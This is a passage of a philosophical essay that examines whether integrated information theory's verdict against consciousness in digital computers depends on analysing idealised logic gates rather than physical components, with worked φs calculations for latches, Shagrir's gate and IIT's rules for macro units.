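The units in this model have two states, 0 and 1, and each has a rule that determines its next state from the present states of the units connected to it. Marshall and colleagues identify the units by their function in the computer, such as storing a bit of the simulated state or passing on a timing signal. They do not mention transistors or voltages in the essay. A Boolean unit behaves much like a textbook logic gate, and Tononi and Boly speak of logic gates when they rely on a calculation of this kind. But no unit stands for a transistor, and one could build a machine with this table from transistors, relays or anything else that follows the rules.

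Time in the model advances in steps, and all 117 units update together at each step, including the units that make up the clock. The clock's signal determines when the data registers change, but no component produces the steps themselves. A real chip has a clock signal but no common step at which all its parts update.

Marshall and colleagues call this level of description the micro grain. That is correct for the model because its units have no parts, but it would be incorrect for a chip, whose gates do. The study is thus a complete analysis of an imaginary world of 117 binary units, and it applies to a physical computer only if that computer has the same causal structure.

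*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which comes from a different school, also objects to the choice of units. It defends the view that consciousness depends on computation, provided the computation belongs to the system itself and is not an outsider's interpretation. On that view, some arguments from IIT go wrong at the start by classifying the candidate as a stored-program computer and taking its hardware elements as the units. This may bring in an external standpoint, since "digital computer" is a category people apply to the machine. The analysis should instead begin with the system's own states, transitions and organization.

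On this objection, the analysis should move away from hardware and towards the organization of the simulated mind. On an objection based on voltages and stray coupling, it would instead move further into the hardware. Critics of both kinds can complain that the analyst took the units from a familiar description of the machine instead of finding them by IIT's own procedure. The functionalist critic also credits proponents with analysing hardware, but the 117 units in their calculation are elements of a logical design, not hardware elements in the sense that transistors are.

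### The search at coarser grains

IIT requires the analyst to compare grains, and an obvious coarse description of the computer would overturn the result. Suppose someone groups the 117 units into four large ones, each with one data register as its visible state, and counts eight updates as one step. These four units then have the same table as P, Q, R and S, because the computer simulates the target exactly. If any grouping were allowed, the computer would have the target's φs and Φ, and functional equivalence would imply equal consciousness.

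The theory allows only some groupings of units. Marshall and colleagues explain that a macro unit must itself satisfy the postulates, in a suitably modified form. It must have intrinsic and irreducible causal power, so that an analyst cannot build an integrated whole out of parts that lack integration. The computer's units are hard to group this way because the multiplexer, the clock and the program registers serve all four simulated units. There is no natural way to divide the computer's units into four groups that are each integrated without the others.

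Marshall and colleagues accept that it is natural to treat logic gates, registers or processing units as "black boxes", macro units whose internal details the analyst ignores. They report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's causal structure at these grains, because the units it has from its own perspective do not correspond to the functions that matter for the simulation, and because the bottlenecks still prevent a complex with high Φ. Only the second reason bears directly on how conscious the computer is, because a computer could differ from its target in structure and still have a high Φ of its own.

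This search starts from the 117 units and considers only larger groups and longer intervals, because the model contains nothing smaller than a unit or faster than an update. Tononi and Koch's 2015 recommendation, to start from real components and find the scale at which causal power peaks, would require searching finer scales as well as coarser ones. The essay includes logic gates among its coarse black boxes, and so recognizes that a gate is not the finest level of a real computer. But the calculation has no level below the Boolean units, so it cannot compare gates with their own parts.

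### Deriving the table from the design

Marshall and colleagues say that computing φs for a large system involves two challenges: obtaining the TPM, and then searching through all the states, partitions and sets of units. Obtaining the TPM is a serious obstacle with a brain, but they think it is not with an artificial system, because the TPM "can be derived directly from the system's architecture and update rules".

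This is the only practical method for the 117-unit computer, since no one could set a machine to each of 10³⁵ states in turn. It is also entirely legitimate there, because the rules define the imaginary machine and an experimenter testing it would find exactly what they predict. A manufactured chip also has an architecture and update rules, but they are a specification, which describes what the designers intended the chip to do and, within limits, what it does.

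A specification can be reliable for all of an engineer's purposes and still be unreliable for IIT. The memory element from the previous section, a loop of two inverters, is an example. According to the gate diagram, each output at the next step is the opposite of the other output's current value. The table's middle column follows this rule. The last column shows what happens in a physical loop if someone forces the two outputs to the stated values and then releases them.

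| Present outputs | Next outputs by the gate rule | Where the physical loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 00 | 11 | 01 or 10 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 or 10 |

The columns agree for 01 and 10, the two states in which the loop stores a bit, but not for 00 and 11. Under the gate rule, a loop that starts at 00 alternates between 00 and 11 forever, but a physical loop becomes metastable and then settles into 01 or 10.

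An engineer can ignore the last two rows because a working latch is almost never in those states, but an IIT analysis must include them because its calculation gives equal weight to every possible state. The analyst cannot simply correct the two rows either. When the physical loop starts from 00, its outputs always end up opposite, so their next states are not independent, as the formalism requires them to be. A shorter time step would avoid this problem, but the voltages would then be between 0 and 1, which a table with two states per wire cannot describe.

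Proponents could reply that such details do not affect the conclusion. The computer fragments because of one-way paths and bottlenecks, and a latch in an abnormal state would not create a path back from the registers to the clock. This reply is reasonable and may be right for this architecture, but it depends on knowing which paths exist, and the analyst has taken the list of paths from the design as well. It is an empirical question whether an ordinary clocked processor has significant influences that are not marked in its design, like those in Thompson's evolved circuit, and deriving the table from the architecture takes for granted that there are none.

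### What computers do and what they are

Marshall and colleagues conclude that computers and AI systems "are not conscious in virtue of what they do", meaning the functions they perform. Whether they can be conscious in virtue of what they are, meaning their causal power, "remains to be studied". Proponents had already drawn this distinction in 2021, when *What we are is more than what we do* described consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing".

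The calculation gives good support to the claim about doing, at least within IIT and with the older formula for φs. One pair of systems with the same function but different causal structures is enough to show that function does not determine consciousness. The systems can be imaginary, so it doesn't matter that none of their units corresponds to a transistor. A functionalist would accept the arithmetic but reject IIT's postulates.

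But after presenting the results, Marshall and colleagues also conclude in the essay that standard digital computer architectures do not support a complex with high Φ and therefore do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. This goes beyond the statement that the matter remains to be studied, unless that statement refers only to other kinds of machine. The essay's research plan suggests that it does, because the plan covers neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate nervous systems, and quantum machines.

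On either reading, an architecture does not fully specify a machine. Two processors with the same architecture could differ in their transistors, their power supplies and the coupling between their wires, and IIT counts all of these as part of what a processor is if they make a causal difference. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report from Google DeepMind and several universities, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) similarly treat computation and intrinsic causal structure as different levels of description. They conclude that disagreement about conscious AI is partly about which grain of description is critical. In IIT, the critical grain is supposed to be the one with the highest φs. Marshall and colleagues plan to focus particularly on coarser grains in future work, again deriving the tables from the design. Their plan does not include analysing an ordinary processor at any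 grain finer than its logic.

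## Does a model made of clocked gates already assume the intended computation?

A table derived from a computer's architecture describes what each gate is supposed to do, which is part of the computation the designers intended. That suggests an argument against the published verdict:

1. A diagram of clocked gates is a specification. It lays down which bits depend on which others, and at which step.
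2. Builders can meet one specification with relays, vacuum valves or transistors.
3. If an analyst takes the gates as units, every machine that meets the specification gets the same TPM and, in the same state, the same φs and Φ.
4. The result therefore concerns an organisation that many machines share, and it would stay the same whatever happened inside their gates.
5. So proponents, who deny that computation is enough for consciousness, have judged the computer by its computation.

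The argument is right that the published calculation has a gap, but it overstates how much two machines with the same diagram have in common, and its last step uses "computation" in two senses.

### Two machines with one diagram

Porter called his relay computer a "logical" design as opposed to an electronic circuit. His NOT gate is a single relay. While the coil is off, the switch connects the output to the power supply. When the input turns the coil on, the switch opens and the output loses power. If an engineer copied his diagram onto a chip, using a pair of transistors for each NOT gate, every wire in one machine would have a counterpart in the other, and the two would carry the same bit at every step. If the gates are the units, the same table describes both machines. It leaves out the relays' moving contacts and springs and the transistors' stored charges.

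How well the machines match depends on how detailed the diagram is. Porter stores a bit in one relay, whose switch keeps powering its own coil once it has turned on. A chip's latch needs two inverters, each holding the other in its current state. A diagram that shows each stored bit as a box fits both machines, but one that shows the inverters fits only the chip. An IIT analyst working from the detailed diagrams would count one self-sustaining unit per bit in the relay machine and two mutually sustaining units per bit in the chip, and would get different tables for the two machines.

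Some of Porter's OR gates can pass influence backward, whereas the OR symbol in a diagram passes it in one direction only, and this difference matters more to IIT. The simplest way to build OR from relay wiring is to join the two input wires, so that the output has power if either input does. But current can run both ways along a joined wire. Suppose b and c are joined to make "b or c", and c and d are joined to make "c or d". Power on d then travels back through c and turns on "b or c", even if b and c are both 0. Porter adds relays where this would cause an error, but prefers joined wires wherever the backward current does no harm. A machine built this way can therefore contain return paths that never cause an error and that its gate diagram leaves out. Since φs is zero unless influence can return to every unit, these paths could determine whether a set of units counts as integrated.

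Two machines with the same specification therefore have the same TPM only if their gates affect one another exactly as the diagram shows, in every state an experimenter could impose. If they do, the formulas give the same φs values for the gates in both machines.

The theory can still give different results for the two machines when their gates have equal values, because the gates' value must also be higher than that of every overlapping set of finer or coarser units. The parts of a relay and the parts of a transistor have different causal powers, so the gates might have the highest value in one machine but not in the other. The fourth step of the argument is therefore correct about the published calculation, which covered only the Boolean units, but incorrect about a complete application of the theory.

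### Sameness of organisation and sameness of function

Proponents can accept most of the argument and deny that it harms their view. They mean to track causal organisation, and never held that the material matters for its own sake. If a relay machine and a chip really have the same causal organisation, they should get the same verdict.

They can add that the states of gates are physical facts. Porter connected small lights to the wires of his computer to show which had power, and loaded starting values into its registers before a run. With enough switches and lights, someone could fill in IIT's table for the gates by experiment. An AND gate responds to its two inputs in the same way whether the program is adding numbers or sorting names. The description can be accurate even though it began as a plan, just as an architect's drawing can accurately show which walls of a house bear weight.

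This kind of sameness is much stricter than the functional equivalence that proponents reject. The table below compares four ways two systems can match, with examples from the earlier sections.

| What the two systems share | Example | Must φs be equal? |
|---|---|---|
| The same outputs for the same inputs | A network with feedback and a feed-forward network that imitates it | No |
| The same states when someone reads certain registers at intervals | The 117-unit computer and its four-unit target | No |
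| The same sequence of overall states, matched one to one | The three coin-counting circuits | No |
| The same response of every unit to every intervention | A relay machine and a chip with one accurate gate diagram | Yes, for those units |

In the first three rows, the systems can differ in which parts affect which, and φs measures exactly this. In the last row, the systems no longer differ in this way at the level of the gates. The charge that proponents have judged the computer by its computation is false if "computation" means a program or an input–output function. It is true if "computation" means the pattern of dependence among the gates, but IIT was always supposed to measure that pattern.

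The reply assumes that the two states of a gate belong to the machine. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* distinguishes implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it. A machine *implements* a computation if its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change in step with them, across all the relevant inputs and disturbances. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation only if each group of physical states that counts as one computational state is also a real distinction in the machine, with effects of its own, rather than a grouping that an observer chose. This condition comes from a functionalist defence of simulated consciousness, but proponents of IIT need something like it too, because a gate's 0 and 1 are groups of voltages.

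### One device, two logical functions

The same device can support more than one such grouping. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case:

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 medium | Input 2 high |
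|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | low | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 high** | medium | medium | high |

Suppose an engineer counts low and medium as 0 and high as 1. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If the engineer counts medium as 1 instead, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same device can be described just as accurately as an OR gate.

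*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, distinguishes this freedom from another that philosophers often conflate with it. One can *regroup* the voltages, as in Shagrir's example, or keep the groups and *rename* them. Any ordinary AND gate becomes an OR gate if the lower voltage range stands for "true" and the higher one for "false". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) relies on an example of renaming, with +5 V and 0 V as the two values, to argue that computational structure has no physical significance of its own and so cannot be the basis of consciousness.

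Renaming a unit's states makes no difference to IIT's calculations. The two units in the first section copy each other with an error rate of one in ten. If we swap the names 0 and 1 on unit B alone, each unit takes on the opposite of the other's state, so a logician would call them inverters. The state that used to be 11 is now 10, and it still leads to itself with a probability of 0.81. Cutting one connection still lowers this probability to 0.45, and φs is still 1.37. Only the headings of the table's rows and columns have changed, so every probability that enters the formula is the same.

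### What regrouping does to φs

Regrouping is different, as a small system made from two of Shagrir's gates can show. Let each gate receive both outputs, its own and the other's, as its two inputs. Applying the formulas in Albantakis and colleagues to this invented pair gives the following values of φs:

| Present output of both gates | Low and medium count as 0 (AND) | Medium and high count as 1 (OR) |
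|---|---|---|
| Low | State 00, φs = 0 | State 00, φs = 2 |
| Medium | State 00, φs = 0 | State 11, φs = 0 |
| High | State 11, φs = 2 | State 11, φs = 0 |

In the bottom row, both gates are 1 under the AND grouping and will be 1 again at the next step. If the analyst replaces the signal each gate receives from the other with a coin toss, each gate stays at 1 only half the time, so the probability that both do drops from 1 to 0.25, and the loss is log₂ 4, or 2. Under the OR grouping, each gate's own 1 is enough to keep it at 1, so cutting the connections changes nothing. The same physical state therefore counts as an integrated whole under the AND grouping and as two separate units under the OR grouping.

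(These gates never err, so the cap that Mayner and colleagues introduced would reduce both 2s to zero. With a little random noise in the outputs, the revised formula would again give a positive value in those two places, and zero for the other grouping.)

The difference comes from which voltages the analyst treats as the same. The words "AND" and "OR" do not explain it, since swapping the names 0 and 1 can turn one into the other. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Grouping medium with high makes it an OR gate, while grouping medium with low makes it an exclusive-OR gate, whose output is 1 only if its inputs differ. Renaming cannot explain this difference, because no exchange of 0 and 1 turns OR into exclusive OR.

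IIT's formal requirements rule out some groupings, such as one that puts low and high together and sets medium apart. When the outputs of the two Shagrir gates in the pair are both in the combined group, they may match or differ. If they match, both gates stay in the group, and if they differ, both go to medium. An analyst who knew only the groups couldn't tell which would happen, but would find that the two gates always end up in the same group. This violates the requirement that the units' next states be independent. The AND and OR groupings both pass this test, so the test doesn't show which of them is right.

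### Letting φs choose the grouping

Papayannopoulos and colleagues survey several ways philosophers of computation have proposed to decide what such a device computes. For Gualtiero Piccinini, it depends on how the device interacts with its immediate surroundings. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst keep all three ranges and treat the three-valued function as the real one. Shagrir holds that the gate implements all the functions at once but computes the one that fits what its states represent. IIT cannot use Piccinini's answer or Shagrir's, because both depend on things outside the system.

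Integrated information theory's own answer is to choose the grouping with the highest φs. Albantakis and colleagues explicitly apply this rule to states. A neuron might have two states (some spikes in a tenth of a second, or none), four, or as many as 256, and the right number is the one that makes the system containing the neuron most irreducible. If we consider only the two groupings for the pair of Shagrir gates, the rule selects the AND grouping when both outputs are high and the OR grouping when both are low. This choice doesn't depend on any observer's purpose, but it would surprise an engineer, because the same hardware would be two AND gates at one moment and two OR gates at another.

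If units could have three states, treating each range as a separate state would give a φs of log₂ 9, or about 3.17, when both outputs are high or both are low. That is higher than the φs from either binary grouping, and it agrees with Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst. IIT currently allows only two states per unit, so an analyst would have to describe each gate as several finer units or choose a binary grouping. Whether the grouped units are eligible depends on IIT's other rules for units.

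In an ordinary chip, the corresponding question is where to draw the line between 0 and 1. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) points out that an observer could move the line from 0.5 V to 0.25 V and read a different computation from the machine without touching it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers a similar worry by separating convention from mechanism. The name "1" is a convention and engineers set the threshold, but after that the device determines whether a voltage in the "1" range drives another transistor or changes a stored bit.

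The choice of threshold is less arbitrary than either passage suggests. The 5-volt inverter described earlier switches abruptly at an input of 2.5 V. If the threshold between 0 and 1 is also 2.5 V, the inverter always turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If the threshold is 1.25 V, inputs between 1.25 and 2.5 V count as 1s but still produce a 1. The inverter then fails on a third of its 1s, assuming all input voltages are equally likely. The inverter's behavior is therefore a reason to put the threshold at the steep part of its curve, and a proponent could reasonably say that engineers discovered this division as much as they imposed it.

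But under IIT, a line isn't preferable just because it makes the gates predictable. Predictability usually raises φs under the original formula but can lower it under the revised one, because the cap on φs shrinks as the next state becomes certain. If the two copying units erred one time in five instead of one in ten, the original φs would fall from 1.37 to 0.87, while the revised φs would rise from 0.30 to 0.64. A line that made a chip's gates look unreliable might therefore beat the engineer's line, provided IIT's rules for coarse units let this kind of unreliability count.

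Mayner and colleagues found a similar dependence in a worked example. They merged two units that each behave like an imperfect AND gate into one coarse unit, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Whether the coarse unit had a higher φs than the original pair depended on how deterministic the gates were.

Nobody has made this comparison for the voltages of a real chip. The theory has a rule for choosing how to group voltages into states, but the published analysis of a computer started with the states already defined as 0 and 1.

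### Is the gate description relative to an observer?

The philosopher John Searle objected more broadly that computation is not an intrinsic feature of anything, because a physical process counts as computing only when someone interprets its states as symbols. In 2013 he extended the objection to IIT, arguing that information also exists only relative to an observer, whereas a person's consciousness doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) attribute to Searle and Hilary Putnam the view that the method a physical system carries out is "in the eye of the beholder". David Chalmers and Piccinini are among those who dispute this view, on causal, counterfactual or mechanistic grounds.

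Proponents of IIT agree with much of what Searle says about computation, but they define information differently. *Consciousness* describes it as the way a system in its present state constrains its own possible past and future states. In one of the paper's examples, an exclusive-OR element takes input from two others. If the element is off now, its two inputs must have been both on or both off at the previous step, whether or not anyone reads the element or knows what it is for.

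This is a good answer to the claim that information always needs an interpreter. It also answers the extreme version of Searle's and Putnam's argument, that almost any object implements almost any program under a suitable mapping. Such mappings usually pair the states an object happens to pass through with the steps of a program. They fail for the states the object could have been in but wasn't, and IIT's table has a row for each of those.

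This answer does not resolve the problem raised by Shagrir's gate. Shagrir stresses that the gate's two binary descriptions use the same voltages at the same place and time, and that each correctly predicts what the device would do under every combination of inputs. Both satisfy the causal conditions that Chalmers and others use to exclude arbitrary mappings. Once someone has fixed which voltages count as "on", what follows from "on" and "off" is independent of observers. To make the whole description independent, proponents must also let φs determine which voltages count as "on". Searle's objection therefore fails against the theory as written, but a weaker form of it applies to calculations that take the division of voltages into "on" and "off" from the design.

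Campero and colleagues classify IIT as an objection to digital consciousness at the level of physical implementation, rather than at the level of algorithms or of input and output. That is correct for the theory, but the published calculation is at a slightly higher level, because machines with different physics can fit its table.

### Hanson and Walker's hierarchy

Jake Hanson and Sara Walker of Arizona State University made the level of description central to their criticism of IIT. Their 2020 paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, distinguishes three levels. The top level is an abstract machine, defined only by which state follows which. The middle level is an encoding, which assigns each abstract state a string of bits and so determines which bits depend on which. The bottom level consists of the specific gates that connect the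 bits.

Their example is a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. It needs eight states, A to H, which follow one another in a cycle, and three memory elements are enough to store them. They wired up two encodings:

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with feedback | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| One-way circuit | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

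In the one-way circuit, the first bit simply alternates, the second depends on the first and itself, and the third depends on all three. Influence never runs back from a later bit to an earlier one, so Φ is zero. In the other circuit the bits depend on one another in both directions, and the software package PyPhi gave a positive Φ for all eight states. (Hanson and Walker used the version of IIT current at the time.)

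Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT's proponents face a dilemma. If scientists infer consciousness from behaviour, the two tollbooths must be equally conscious, so IIT is wrong about at least one. If scientists infer it from the encoding, they can tell the tollbooths apart only by Φ itself, so no observation could contradict the theory. Hanson and Walker therefore require a theory to ignore every difference below the level at which people infer consciousness.

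Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, had described the difference between such circuits as only a permutation of binary labels. Exchanging the names 0 and 1 on a memory element leaves φs unchanged and requires no new wires. But exchanging whole strings of bits changes which elements are high at each count, so the builder must connect them differently. A proponent can therefore say that Φ differs because the circuits differ physically.

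The dilemma about testing is harder to dismiss. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch propose to test IIT first on people, whose reports can be compared with changes in their brains, and then to extend it to machines. That is a normal way to use a theory, and the demand to ignore all hidden differences would exclude any theory on which internal structure matters. Still, no experiment on the tollbooths could confirm that one has an experience and the other has none, so IIT's conclusion about them depends on whether the extrapolation from people is sound.

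Hanson and Walker also say that the encoding fixes Φ, so a circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates must have the same Φ as one built only from NAND gates (AND gates with inverted outputs), provided the memory bits follow the same rules. This would support the charge that IIT assesses an abstract organisation, but the claim holds only if the memory elements are the only units. An exclusive-OR function takes four NAND gates, or five gates of the other kinds (two NOT, two AND and one OR). An analyst who counts every gate as a unit therefore gets tables of different sizes for the two circuits, and φs may differ. The 117-unit computer included units that route and delay signals, as well as those that store the simulated state. The encoding does not determine whether an analyst should treat the memory elements, the gates or the transistors as the units.

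### What the gate model takes from the design

The 117-unit computer has the same table whatever program it runs, so an architect who wanted a large complex would have to change the connections. The gate model therefore measures something about a machine's organisation that its behaviour does not reveal.

When proponents apply such a model to a physical machine, they take several things from the design: the list of units, the division of voltages into two groups, the common time step, the list of connections, and the response to states that never occur in normal use. An experimenter could check the connections and responses on a real machine, and might find extra paths like those in Porter's joined wires. These checks can't settle the choice of units, groups and time step, because a gate table can be accurate even if another choice has a higher φs.

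A gate-level result supports a conditional claim about any machine with that table: if the gates affect one another as drawn, they form only the complexes that the calculation finds at that grain. To extend this claim to Porter's computer, a proponent would have to compare its gates with their coils, springs and contacts. To extend it to a chip, they would have to compare the gates with transistors and the charges that move through them.

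## Does a transistor or a logic gate qualify as a unit under the theory's own rules?

Comparing the φs of a chip's gates with the φs of its transistors makes sense only if both qualify as units under IIT, and not every group of parts that engineers have named does. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues set out the conditions and apply them to several small invented networks. Nobody has published the same test for a transistor, a gate or a latch, so the results here come from applying the published rules to simplified models of those components.

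### Micro units and macro units

Micro units, the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe, are potential units without having to pass a test. A micro unit may even have a φs of zero by itself.

A macro unit combines several micro units, several micro time steps, or both. To define one, an analyst has to specify four things:

- **Constituents:** the finer units it consists of. These may themselves be small macro units, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units.
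- **Update grain:** the number of finer steps that determine its state.
- **Mapping:** a rule that turns every possible sequence of its constituents' states into either 0 or 1.
- **Share of the background:** the outside units through which it may affect other units during an update that takes several steps.

The candidate then has to meet these conditions:

1. Its constituents, taken as a system in their present state, have a φs above zero.
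2. That φs is higher than the φs of any valid system that one could build from some of the same constituents, at the same time grain or a finer one.
3. It shares no constituents and no background with any other unit of the same system, and none of its constituents serve as another unit's background.

Marshall and colleagues call a candidate that meets the second condition "maximally irreducible within". Unlike a complex, a unit only has to be more irreducible than what lies inside it, because it is meant to be part of something larger. The intrinsic units of a complex are the eligible units that give the complex as a whole the highest φs. The analyst has to search for them in rounds, because the eligible units determine which systems can be built next, and those systems may themselves become units.

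The third condition prevents the analyst from counting the same causal power twice. On a chip, it would affect anything that many gates share, such as the power supply. If gates are macro units that update over several steps, the analyst may assign the supply to only one of them. That gate's effects on other gates through the supply then count, and the analyst replaces every other gate's influence on the supply with noise.

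The theory also treats time differently than an engineer would. At every micro step, the analyst recalculates a macro unit's state from its last few steps. A unit with an update grain of one clock cycle could therefore change state at any moment in the cycle, whereas a register changes only when the clock signal rises.

These tests on units are fairly new. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) already assessed groups of parts as single elements and looked for the level at which Φ was highest. According to Marshall and colleagues, the theory then required only the whole system to be irreducible, and the analyst checked this by cutting between micro elements, often through a macro element. They came to think this contradicted the claim that the system exists for itself as a collection of macro units.

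### Why exactly two states

Micro units have only two states because they have no internal mechanism that could distinguish a third. Marshall and colleagues add that if units could have any number of states, any amount of causal power could be hidden inside a single unit.

Suppose ten memory bits each keep their own value and don't affect one another. As a system they have a φs of zero, because cutting them apart changes nothing. If an analyst treated them as a single unit with 1,024 states, no cut could pass between the bits, and the original formula would give this unit a φs of 10. The first condition would exclude it, since its parts are not integrated. But a milder version of the same error could affect units whose parts do interact, and Marshall and colleagues give this as their reason for limiting macro units to two states as well. With more than two, mechanisms inside the unit would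 contribute to the macro level's φs even though macro-level cuts could not reach them.

If a wire is a macro unit, a voltage change that stays within the range for 0 or the range for 1 does not exist for the system at that grain. An analyst who thinks finer differences matter has to represent them with additional units, each of which must also qualify under the theory's rules.

### One unit from two noisy AND gates

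The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* has two micro units, A and B. Each one behaves roughly like an AND gate that takes its own state and its neighbour's as inputs. If both are 1, each has a 95 per cent chance of being 1 at the next step. Otherwise the chance is 5 per cent, except that a unit in state 0 whose neighbour is 1 has a 6 per cent chance. Writing A's state first, the TPM is:

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
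|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 01 | 0.8930 | 0.0470 | 0.0570 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.8930 | 0.0570 | 0.0470 | 0.0030 |
| 11 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

Both units are now 0, and each has a φs of zero by itself. While B is 0, A has a 5 per cent chance of being 1 next whatever its current state, so A has no influence on its own future.

Together, the two units have a slightly higher φs than either has alone. Cutting both connections lowers the probability that 00 leads to 00 from 0.9025 to 0.8930, a loss of 0.015 bits. φs is the smaller of the two φ values, which here is the one for causes. The state 00 is the most likely predecessor of 00, but its probability is only 0.34, because 01 and 10 lead to 00 almost as often. Multiplying 0.015 by 0.34 gives a φs of 0.005. That is higher than zero, so the pair is maximally irreducible within and may form a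 macro unit, α.

There are 14 ways to map the pair's four states onto 0 and 1 (2⁴, minus the two that send every state to the same value). The best one makes α equal to 1 when both A and B are 1, and 0 otherwise. To set α to 0, the analyst puts the pair into 00, 01 and 10 equally often. The result is a unit that mostly copies itself:

| Present state of α | Next 0 | Next 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
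| 1 | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

A single unit has no parts to cut, so the analyst compares its behaviour with chance. Averaged over its two present states, α has a 0.547 probability of being 0 next. If α is 0 now, that probability is 0.997, an increase of 0.865 bits. The probability that α was 0 before, given that it is 0 now, is 0.911. Multiplying 0.911 by 0.865 gives a φs of 0.788.

The coarse description therefore has a φs more than 150 times as high as the fine one. The fine description is weak mainly because 00, 01 and 10 have nearly the same effects, so the present state gives little information about which of them came before. The mapping removes this uncertainty by merging them. The limit to two states raises α's score, since the formulas would give it only 0.14 if it could keep all four states of the pair.

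In this example, a difference of one percentage point decides whether the theory allows a unit with a φs of 0.788. If the 6 per cent chance were 5 per cent like the others, neither unit's state would affect the other's while both are 0. The pair's φs would then be zero and α would not qualify, although α's own table would hardly change.

Under the revised formula for φs, α is still eligible as a unit but no longer has a higher φs than the pair. Since α stays at 0 with a probability of 0.997, its φs can be at most −log₂ 0.997, or 0.004, which is slightly less than the pair's 0.005. Mayner and colleagues varied the 5 per cent error rate and found that the pair always qualifies as a macro unit, but α has a higher φs than the separate units only when the error rate is above 9.6 per cent. So a group of parts can be eligible as a unit without being the grain that the theory selects.

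### Units made out of nothing

Marshall and colleagues use another network to show why the second condition is needed. Four micro units form a square, and all of them are 0. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being 1 next. This rises by 5 percentage points if the unit is already 1, and by 60 points if its horizontal neighbour is 1. At first, vertical neighbours don't influence each other. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024, but a vertical pair has a φs of zero, so treating the pair as one unit would, in their words, build something "out of nothing".

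They then add a weak vertical connection, which raises a unit's chance of being 1 by one percentage point if its vertical neighbour is 1. The pair's φs is now 0.005, so it passes the first condition, but it fails the second because each member alone has a higher φs, 0.024. If the connection instead raises that chance by 25 percentage points, the pair qualifies, because the formulas give it a φs of about 0.17 and each member less than 0.04.

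A φs of 0.005 was enough for the two AND-like units to count as a single unit, but not for this pair. The theory sets no minimum φs for a unit and requires only that the whole have a higher φs than its parts. If the parts have no causal power over themselves, almost any φs above zero is enough.

Albantakis and colleagues had also argued in 2023 that without such a test, the supposed units would "disintegrate" into their constituents. The rule is reasonable given IIT's other commitments, since it would be odd to require a conscious whole to be irreducible but let its elements be arbitrary collections. It would not persuade someone who thinks a part is a unit because of its role in the whole. Engineers and biologists usually identify components by role, and many of those components have no internal feedback.

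The theory does make some room for roles, through the mapping. In the largest example in *Intrinsic units*, eight micro units form two mirror-image halves. Each half qualifies as a unit because its φs of 0.030 is higher than that of any smaller system within it. Its macro state depends on only one of its four members, observed over two steps, much as an engineer identifies the state of a gate with its output. The two macro units together have a φs of 1.118. The system of micro units with the highest φs, 0.135, doesn't disqualify the halves, because it takes two members from each and so isn't contained in either.

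### The transistor and the idealised gate

A transistor is not a micro unit. An experimenter can separately change the charge on its gate electrode, the voltage at its drain and the voltage of the silicon under its channel, and each change affects the current. The current also varies continuously, so it has more than two states. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch proposed transistors as elements, and these would therefore have to qualify as macro units.

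Whether a transistor qualifies depends on how much of its physics the model includes. In the simplest model, the charge on the electrode determines whether the channel conducts, but the channel has no effect on the electrode, so φs is zero and the transistor fails the first condition. In a real transistor, the electrode and the channel face each other across a thin insulator like the plates of a capacitor, and charge on either one attracts or repels charge on the other. This two-way influence might give the transistor a positive φs. To qualify, the transistor would still need a higher φs than every smaller group of parts inside it, and nobody has a table for those parts.

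An idealised inverter has three parts: two transistors, treated as on–off switches, and the output wire. The input sets both switches, and the switches set the wire. The wire doesn't act on the switches, and the switches don't act on each other. Like any feed-forward system, the inverter has a φs of zero, so it can't be a macro unit. AND, OR and NAND gates with any number of switches fail for the same reason if their switches respond only to the inputs. Adding noise to the switches doesn't change this, because it doesn't create feedback.

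This result is awkward for a gate-level analysis. A gate diagram depicts an engineer's idealised gates, but under IIT's rules such a gate is a unit only if it has no parts, so a gate made of switches does not qualify.

### The latch

A latch has the loop that a single gate lacks, because each of its two inverters drives the other. If the two output voltages are the only parts in the model, each takes the opposite of the other's value. With an error rate of one in ten, the latch is the copying pair from the first section with one unit's states renamed, so its φs is 1.37 under the original formula and 0.30 under the revised one. Neither voltage has any φs alone, so the latch easily qualifies as a unit.

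But this model leaves out the transistors. The analyst can't include them by treating the latch as a system of two inverters, because an idealised inverter isn't an eligible unit. Instead, the analyst must model the latch directly from its two wires and four transistors.

Suppose each part does what the circuit requires nine times in ten. A transistor responds to the wire connected to its gate electrode. A wire follows whichever of its two transistors is conducting, and takes either value at random if both conduct or neither does. With the latch storing a bit, the formulas give these results:

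| Parts included | φs |
|---|---|
| Both wires and all four transistors | 0.14 |
| Both wires and one transistor from each inverter | 0.31 |
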